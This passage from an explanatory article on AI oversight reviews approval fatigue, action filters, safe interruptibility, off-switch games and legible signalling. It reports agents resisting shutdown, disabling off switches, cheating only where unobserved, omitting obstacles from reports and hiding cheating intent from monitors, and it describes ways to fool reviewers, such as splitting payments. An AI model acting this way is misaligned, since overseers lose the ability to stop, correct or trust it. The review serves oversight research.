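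In 65 of the 71 cases, these participants did more than run the supplied tests, but often these extra checks couldn't have exposed the mistake. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Running the supplied example again didn't reveal the mistake, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have shown that the balance wasn't zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a defect but didn't realise what it meant.

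A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a program had failed its tests. When one correct program came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second situation, so the result is suggestive at best. If it holds up, people working with an agent that is usually right will quickly lose whatever caution they gained from its last mistake.

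Both papers tested people on finished work, not on announcements of what an agent was about to do. A reviewer can run finished work or compare it with other sources, but a supervisor reading an announcement often has only the agent's stated intention to judge, and may have less time.

### Watching an agent's recorded actions

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing a veto window. It tested 22 people on websites with manipulative features, such as boxes already ticked to share personal data. The participants did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator doing eight others. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping it as disagreement.

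Supervised agents avoided more of the tricks than people did alone. The avoidance rate rose for 10 of the 16 types of trick, stayed at 100 per cent for 4 and fell for 2. It rose from 33 to 80 per cent for unwanted default settings, but fell from 40 to 25 per cent for sites that forced people to register. Each figure comes from only about 11 people, and some of the improvement came from Operator asking for confirmation before certain sensitive steps.

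Participants often stopped a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. They didn't always know that the site was trying to trick them. A supervisor can therefore prevent harm without understanding exactly what is wrong, as long as stopping the agent has little downside.

Watching the agent also narrowed people's attention. They noticed no manipulation in 66 per cent of the supervised tasks, compared with 59 per cent of the tasks they did themselves. Some looked only at the product the agent had chosen. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice, because the display showed only what it was doing. A notice could help by naming the main alternatives the agent rejected.

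### Showing people only some of the actions

If people pay less attention after dozens of prompts, one remedy is *selective telegraphing*, showing the supervisor only the actions that a rule or an automated filter flags as risky. For a similar reason, game designers limit how many enemies can wind up an attack at once.

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter flags 90 per cent of harmful actions and 2 per cent of harmless ones. In 100,000 actions, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged action is really harmful is therefore

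90 / (90 + 1,998) = 0.043

That is about 1 in 23. The supervisor now looks at 2 per cent of the actions, and an action they look at is 43 times as likely to be harmful as before.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a real filter, which uses a quick first check to flag anything doubtful and then a slower check of the flagged actions. On 10,000 real actions, the first check flagged 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones, and the two checks together blocked 0.4 per cent. On 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the first check missed 6.6 per cent, and the two checks together missed 17 per cent. The table applies these rates to the same 100,000 imaginary actions.

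| Filter | Actions flagged | Harmful actions among them | Harmful actions missed by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so people see everything | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0 |
| Anthropic's first check | 8,585 | 1 in 92 | 7 |
| The invented filter | 2,088 | 1 in 23 | 10 |
| Both of Anthropic's checks | 483 | 1 in 6 | 17 |

A stricter filter gives people fewer false alarms but lets more harmful actions through unseen. The designer has to decide which mistake is worse, and the answer will be different for deleting a temporary file than for paying a supplier.

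What happens to a flagged action also matters. If the invented filter blocks everything it flags, it stops 90 of the 100 harmful actions, along with 1,998 harmless ones. If a person reviews the flagged actions instead and refuses 17 per cent of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, they stop only 15. That is more than the 5 they would stop if they saw every action and refused 5 per cent of the harmful ones, but far fewer than the 90 the filter would block. At the 75.8 per cent refusal rate of Hossain and colleagues' best interface, the person would stop 68.

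A person therefore adds most by releasing harmless actions that the filter has blocked, but a careless person also releases harmful ones. Existing systems reduce this risk by having the agent look for another way before it asks a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the paper's example of 10,000 actions from internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewing agent approved all but 7 of the other 720. Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 of those 7 cases and asked the user about the other 3. Without the reviewing agent, it would have interrupted the user 720 times.

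That is a large reduction, but the example doesn't show how many harmful actions the reviewing agent approved. In a separate set of artificial cases where an agent did more than it should, the reviewing agent caught 90.3 per cent.

Fixed rules can also determine which actions people are shown. In simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an agent that split one large payment into small ones got past the rules every time, unless the system also limited the total. The filter or rule has to apply to recent actions taken together, or an agent can cause serious harm without triggering a notice.

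### Whether people still need to read the signals

Auto mode catches 89 per cent of dangerous commands, without fatigue and with almost no help from people. This is a strong argument against requiring human-readable announcements for routine commands. If a company has to choose between auto mode and a developer who approves every prompt by reflex, the evidence favours auto mode.

Anthropic's system for catching harmful actions in auto mode is weaker when the decision depends on what the user wanted. In the cases Anthropic examined where the system missed a harmful action, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite shared history. The user can settle this with a yes or no. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards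 for people who check every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Automated reviewers can also be fooled. Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead theirs during testing, and warn that it doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions. Auto mode reduces the first risk by withholding the agent's explanations from the reviewer, so the agent can't use them to win approval. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked auto mode with artificial cases. Auto mode missed 12 per cent of them at first, and 7 per cent after Anthropic improved it.

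In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but points out that auto mode still let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He also doubts that any automated reviewer could catch an apparently normal instruction to install a package that secretly steals data. A person reading the same instruction would probably miss it too, so he proposes keeping agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

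The best reply to the objection is to divide the work. A machine can read every announcement and pass a few to a person, with a plain statement of the action's consequence and the reason for doubt. The machine can only review actions that the agent announces and holds, so announcements are still necessary, but most no longer need to be written for people.

In an example Anthropic gives from its own offices, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next, which left the user with a single question about an action that clearly mattered.

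Both companies also bring in a person after repeated denials. Auto mode returns to manual approval after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Codex stops its current work after 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's documentation. A user who disagrees with a denial can let the agent retry that exact action once, but this doesn't approve similar actions later.

None of these studies tested whether people make better decisions when they see only the few actions a machine has picked out. The simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?* suggest that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are the ones that matter, but the researchers had to assume how quickly people tire. Real supervisors might read a rare notice carefully. They might also dismiss it because 22 of the last 23 were false alarms, or stop watching the agent because they expect the machine to warn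 them.

A trial would need people to supervise agents on their own work, with harmful actions as rare as they are in practice. If 1 action in 1,000 were harmful, the trial would need 100,000 actions to give people 100 chances to catch one. Twenty supervisors, each with one agent taking 500 actions a day, could get through that many in two working weeks. Each supervisor would have about five harmful actions to catch, which the researchers could simulate so that a missed one did no damage.

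## Training agents to signal truthfully and to accept interruption

Training can give an agent a reason not to telegraph its intentions. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing a task and 0 if a supervisor stops it. If announcing the task leads to a stop 10 per cent of the time, the agent averages 0.9 when it announces and 1.0 when it stays silent. Training strengthens whatever behaviour gets more reward, so over many attempts the agent will announce less, or word its announcements so that fewer people object.

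The reward is part of the problem because the agent receives the same amount for completing a task that people would have wanted to stop. A developer could add a bonus of more than 0.1 for each announcement, but the agent would get it as easily for an empty announcement as for a useful one. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove the penalty for being stopped or to give the agent a reason to ask.

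### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that learns by trial and error. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Working outside therefore earns about 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, so the person has in effect changed its task while only trying to keep it dry.

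An agent is safely interruptible, in their definition, if it learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again, however often people have done so before. Whether an agent has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate how much reward will follow each action:

Q-learning: value = reward + γ × value of the best next action

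Sarsa: value = reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

γ makes later rewards count for less and can be ignored here. In the opening example, the best action after an announcement is to finish the task, which is worth 1. Q-learning uses that figure even when the supervisor stops the agent, so it values announcing at 1, the same as silence. Sarsa averages in the stops and values announcing at 0.9. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Their variant, Safe Sarsa, is safely interruptible because it uses the action the agent would have chosen instead of the one the supervisor imposed.

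The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, so the stop button can't always work early in training, though its reliability approaches 100% as training continues. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not for a robot at the edge of a cliff.

Safe interruptibility also gives the agent no reason to announce its actions. If writing an announcement lowers the agent's reward by even 0.01, the agent again does better by staying silent. The property is therefore most useful when software holds each action until the agent has announced it.

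Langlois and Everitt (2021) found in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that ignoring interruptions has a drawback. In one of their small grid worlds, a supervisor could freeze the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. Q-learning and a version of Sarsa much like Safe Sarsa did not disable the switch. Ordinary Sarsa learned to disable it, and so did evolution strategies, a method that tries many variants of an agent and builds on those that earn the most reward.

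In another grid world, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but drinking it made the agent often move at random afterwards. The agents that had disabled the off switch did not drink it, but those that had left the switch alone did, because they ignored anything that later interfered with their choices.

Some interruptions are also worth planning for. Orseau and Armstrong leave open how an agent should handle a shutdown announced in advance, such as one at 2 a.m. every night. The agent shouldn't resist it, but it should leave its work in a safe state. An agent that assumes nobody will interrupt it might start moving a database at 1:55 a.m. and be shut down partway through.

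They also leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, can easily be given the property. Developers usually train language-model agents by making behaviour more likely if it led to a high total reward. In that respect the training resembles evolution strategies more than Q-learning, so developers shouldn't assume that being stopped will have no effect on what these agents learn.

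### When an agent gains by asking

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical robot that has a reason to ask before acting, because its goal is to do what is good for a person but it is uncertain what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or tell the person what it plans to do and wait for an answer, as at an approval gate.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1, and only the person knows which. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

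0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5

A faultless person would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so asking is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0

The robot gains 0.5 by asking because the person prevents that much harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a perfectly rational person is never worse than the other two choices. Asking is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

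If the person makes the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time, asking is worth only

0.9 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.1 × (−5) = 8.05

The robot now does better by acting without asking. Almost all of the loss comes from good actions that the person wrongly stops. With these figures, asking is better only if the person errs less than about 5.3 per cent of the time.

Real reviewers do worse than that. At the refusal rates Hossain and colleagues measured with their best interface, asking is worth 7.60. But if the bad outcome were −100 instead of −5, acting at once would be worth −1 and asking would be worth 5.30. An agent with these aims would handle small matters alone and ask about serious ones, which is roughly what a busy supervisor wants. Clearer notices would give it more reason to ask if they led people to stop fewer good actions.

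The theory depends on the agent being uncertain, because an agent that is sure an action is good gains nothing by asking and loses whenever the person wrongly refuses. Sometimes the agent is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But an overconfident agent could treat a competent adult the same way. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Ryan Carey that an agent can still resist correction if it starts with wrong beliefs about people's values or how rationally they behave. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

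The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their example, an agent has some code for deleting a person's files. The code works either on an old version of the operating system or on a new one. The agent knows which kind of code it has, and only the person knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely:

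| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5, the computer crashes |
| New system | −1, nothing is deleted | +5 |

If the agent always asks "May I run the code?", the person's best policy is to agree only on the new system, and the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. It is therefore best for the agent to act without asking some of the time, even though both want the same outcome and the person is perfectly rational.

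The agent's question doesn't tell the person which kind of code the agent has. If it did, the person could approve only the two good combinations, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent that can pass on everything it has observed can always leave the decision to the person. But partial improvements are less predictable. In some of their games, letting the agent send a short message, or giving the person more information, makes it best for the agent to ask less often.

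### Learning which steps to ask about

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend the single decision to a series. At each step the agent either acts or asks, while the supervisor either trusts or oversees it. Oversight can change the action only if the agent asks and the supervisor oversees, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

Both players receive the same reward. In a grid world with lava, it was

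−50 if the action is unsafe, −0.1 if the agent asks, −0.1 if the supervisor oversees

with a further small cost for each step. Since the players share a reward, the agent can't gain at the supervisor's expense. Overman and Bayati prove a similar result for some games in which the rewards differ. In these games, whenever the agent gains by acting instead of asking, the supervisor doesn't lose. One condition is that being asked must not benefit the supervisor in itself.

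The agent in the grid world had learned its route before the researchers added lava across it. The supervisor could recognise danger but didn't know the route, and corrected the agent by choosing a safe move at random. Training reduced the share of unsafe moves from about 15 per cent to zero, and each player ended up intervening 28.2 per cent of the time.

A second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant had vague instructions, such as being asked to place someone's first cryptocurrency trade without being told the amount. Across ten training runs, the agent learned to ask at 99.4 per cent of risky steps and only 3.9 per cent of safe ones. However, the "human" supervisor was also a language model, which learned to oversee 99.8 per cent of the risky steps. The scenarios also specified which steps were risky and how much harm they could do, which developers often don't know.

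An agent would have less reason to ask an inattentive supervisor for oversight. With the penalties from the grid world, and ignoring later steps, asking a supervisor who always oversees is worthwhile if the chance of an unsafe action is above 0.2 per cent. If the supervisor oversees only one request in ten, the threshold rises to 2 per cent. If habituation leads supervisors to approve everything, they will let unsafe actions through, and an agent that learns from them will also learn that asking is pointless.

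### Whether current agents accept a stop

Some language models have continued working after being warned that they were about to be shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and carried on in 88 to 95 per cent of trials.

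Thorstad doubts that the resistance to shutdown in these tests is much evidence about catastrophic risks. The task was harmless, and an instruction to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, though only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. Thorstad also argues that technical solutions to shutdown resistance can make agents considerably less capable.

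More recent models mostly stop when asked. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of agents at work and gave seven models a way to check that a request carried the operator's digital signature. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on software repairs, 3.6 per cent on command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent in recorded conversations with developers. The worst result was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks.

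The signature check seems to have mattered a lot. In earlier runs without it, Qwen's rate on the command-line tasks was 47.5 per cent, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 was 23 per cent, compared with zero when the check was in place. An agent that can't tell who sent a request may have good reason to ignore it. The researchers also hid stop requests in files the agents were reading. Stopping was the wrong response to these, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 in only one.

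Some agents kept working even after confirming the signature. In one case, Kimi K3 explained that its fix was finished but not yet submitted. In another, it responded to a stop request about its budget with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." Rewards for finished work could produce this behaviour without giving the agent a general wish to survive, although the experiment didn't identify the cause.

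A supervisor may also want the agent to continue with different instructions. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web agents based on six language models by adding to, revising or withdrawing part of a request midway. Even capable agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions. Training for interruption therefore has to cover whether the agent stops and what it does next.

### Rewarding actions that reveal the goal

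An agent can also learn to make its behaviour informative. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, add a term to the agent's objective:

expected reward + β × I(action; goal | situation)

The second term measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by seeing what the agent does in a given situation. Suppose two goals are equally likely, one on the left and one on the right. If the agent always steps towards its goal, its first step carries one bit of information, which is enough to identify the goal. If it steps straight ahead for either goal, that step carries no information. A positive β rewards the agent for revealing its goal, and a negative β rewards the agent for hiding it.

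Strouse and colleagues trained an agent called Alice to reach one of two corners of a small grid. A second agent, Bob, had to reach the same corner but could learn which one only by watching her. With a positive β, Alice's first move revealed her goal. With a negative β, she went straight up for as long as she could before turning, and Bob took about 30 per cent longer to reach the goal. Alice took no longer, because the grid offered several equally short routes.

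In a second game, Alice could take a key that fitted only one door, which revealed her goal, or hide her goal by making a detour for a master key. In about half of the training runs with a negative β, she learned to take the detour.

The method needs no model of the observer, which makes it easy to apply but also means that people may not understand the agent's signals. For example, an agent could give its temporary files odd numbers when it plans to delete something and even numbers when it doesn't. The numbering would carry a full bit of information, but a supervisor who didn't know the code couldn't interpret it.

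Legible planning avoids this by including a model of what the observer expects. It extends the legibility formula for robot paths to a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads, with some probability, to a new situation and a reward. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) describes a version in which the agent's reward for an action is the probability an observer would then assign to its true goal. If the observer thinks all goals are equally likely beforehand, that is

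legible reward = P(action | true goal) / sum of P(action | goal) over all goals

In the earlier example, an agent is going to archive emails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people expect an archiving agent to start by creating a folder 60 per cent of the time and by listing the emails 40 per cent of the time. They expect a deleting agent to start by creating a folder 5 per cent of the time and by listing the emails 95 per cent of the time. Creating the folder first then gets a reward of 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05) ≈ 0.92, while listing the emails first gets 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95) ≈ 0.30. The planner adds up these rewards over the whole task, so it may choose a less informative step now if that leads to clearer ones later.

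Supervisors often see only part of what an agent does. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) describes a way to plan for an observer with a limited view, such as one who sees only three cells of a maze. In its simulations, these plans informed the observer much better than ordinary plans, which made no attempt to show the goal before reaching it. A software agent could likewise put its most revealing step in the activity log that its supervisor reads, instead of in a temporary folder that nobody opens. Both the observer and the agent were simulated, as in Strouse's experiments, so neither study shows how much people would benefit.

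Agents that communicate in words need a different kind of training. Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its explanations harder to follow. To counter this, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models to write for a less capable checker. The training repeats three steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
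2. A larger model, the helpful prover, earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover earns rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, which supply harder examples for training the next verifier.

During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under time pressure also became more accurate when they checked the helpful prover's work. They became less accurate when they checked the sneaky prover's work, so the same procedure also produced a model that was better at misleading people.

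A developer could adapt this method to telegraphs by having the verifier read an announcement and predict what the agent will do. The sneaky version of the agent would try to get a harmful action past the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues tested the method on solutions to problems, which a checker can work through line by line, but an announcement of a future action gives the checker less to examine.

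### Reversing the signal

Dragan and colleagues have also studied deceptive motion, which reverses the objective for legible motion. The software looks for a path that makes the true goal seem less likely to the observer instead of more likely.

In the earlier example, a robot hand showed which of two objects it was reaching for by swinging out to the right, which made its path 8 per cent longer. If the hand instead goes straight up the middle for the first half of the reach, it adds the same 8 per cent, but the observer still can't tell which object it is reaching for. If it swings just as far to the left, the path is 63 per cent longer and the observer expects the wrong object, giving the true goal a probability of only 0.225.

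*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes a planning algorithm by Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati that can likewise produce either legible or obscure plans, depending on how it guides the search. An agent that can signal clearly can also mislead, so a developer has to check which objective it learned.

A trained agent could learn to mislead its supervisor, even if no one intended it to, if it is stopped less often when its announcements are misleading. Game designers, by contrast, mislead players deliberately with attacks like Margit's delayed blows in Elden Ring.

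### Whether reports match conduct

When software generates a notice from the pending command, the agent can't misstate the recipient or the amount. But supervisors may still rely on the agent's own words to learn why it chose that command, what it plans to do next and what happened earlier.

A language model's stated reasoning can look complete but leave out something that influenced its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent of the time. Both models are now old, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

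Reports of finished work can also leave things out. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two of its tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had. A supervisor reading such a report would wrongly believe the work was complete, even if every statement in it was true. Adding instructions to Codex substantially reduced these omissions. Agents have also sometimes denied doing things they had done.

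The *ShutdownMod* tests show a more direct mismatch between words and actions. In 18.5 per cent of the non-compliant responses in the recorded developer conversations, the agent agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone. Some of these agents may have misunderstood the interface, since they gave no reason for a delay. On the software repairs and command-line tasks, most non-compliant agents issued another command without refusing or asking for more time. Biyani and colleagues point out that a monitor looking only for explicit refusals would miss most of these cases.

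### Measuring fidelity and rewarding it

Whether an agent does what it announced is easier to measure than whether it was sincere. The agent records each announcement in a fixed format, with the action, its target and its scale. Separate software logs the agent's actions and compares them with its announcements.

The comparison has to measure both the share of announcements that were accurate and the share of actions that were correctly announced. Suppose an agent announces 100 actions, carries out 96 as described, changes the target of the other 4, and runs 10 commands that it never announced. Its announcements are 96 per cent accurate, but it correctly announced only 96 of its 110 actions, or 87 per cent. A developer who rewarded only the first figure would encourage the agent to announce easy actions and leave out the rest.

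An agent could also do well on both counts by being vague, since "update some records" matches almost anything. To prevent this, a developer could show the announcement to a reader, either a person or a small model, and ask how likely various outcomes are. The agent's score would then be

log₂(probability of the actual outcome after reading / probability before reading)

If the reader initially gives the right outcome a probability of 50 per cent and a clear notice raises it to 95 per cent, the agent scores 0.93. A notice that gives no information scores 0, and a misleading one that lowers the probability to 5 per cent scores far worse, at −3.32. The reader has to be someone who supervises agents, or a good substitute for one. Otherwise the agent may learn to write in a private code.

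The reward also has to outweigh the benefit of silence, which was 0.1 in the opening example. If software compares every action with its announcement, a penalty slightly above 0.1 for each unannounced action is enough. If it checks only one action in twenty, the penalty has to exceed 2.

When a supervisor stops an action, the developer can't compare what the agent announced with what it did, and the stopped actions may be the ones with the most misleading announcements. The developer can recover some of these comparisons by letting the agent carry out some of the stopped actions on a copy of the data.

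The greater danger is that the agent learns to pass the check without becoming more truthful. In a small example by Langlois and Everitt, an agent can do a task in a simulation or in reality, and in either place it can work honestly or cheat by exploiting a flaw in the reward. A supervisor first runs the agent in the simulation and aborts the real task if it cheats there. The agent's reward is 2 for honest work in reality, 3 for cheating in reality, 1 for cheating in the simulation, and −3 for an aborted task.

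| Learning method | Where it chooses to work | What it does in the simulation | What it does in reality | Usual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat, but the supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Cheats | Would cheat | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Cheats | 3 |

Each method gave the same result in all 100 training runs. Evolution strategies earned the most by behaving well only where the supervisor was looking. Langlois and Everitt argue that the Q-learning agent is preferable despite its low reward, because its cheating is obvious and shows the developer that the reward is flawed.

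Language models can also learn to hide their intentions. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. At first it often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat, so another model could catch it by reading the reasoning. When the researchers penalised such statements during training, the model eventually learned to leave them out, but much of the cheating continued.

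Comparing announcements with logged actions is safer than penalising suspicious words, because the agent can't improve its score just by sounding innocent. But it could still do the harmful part of its work where the log doesn't record it. Developers can test for this by keeping some checks out of training, such as a second log that never affects the reward. If the agent's announcements come to match the first log better but not the second, the agent has learned which actions the first log records.
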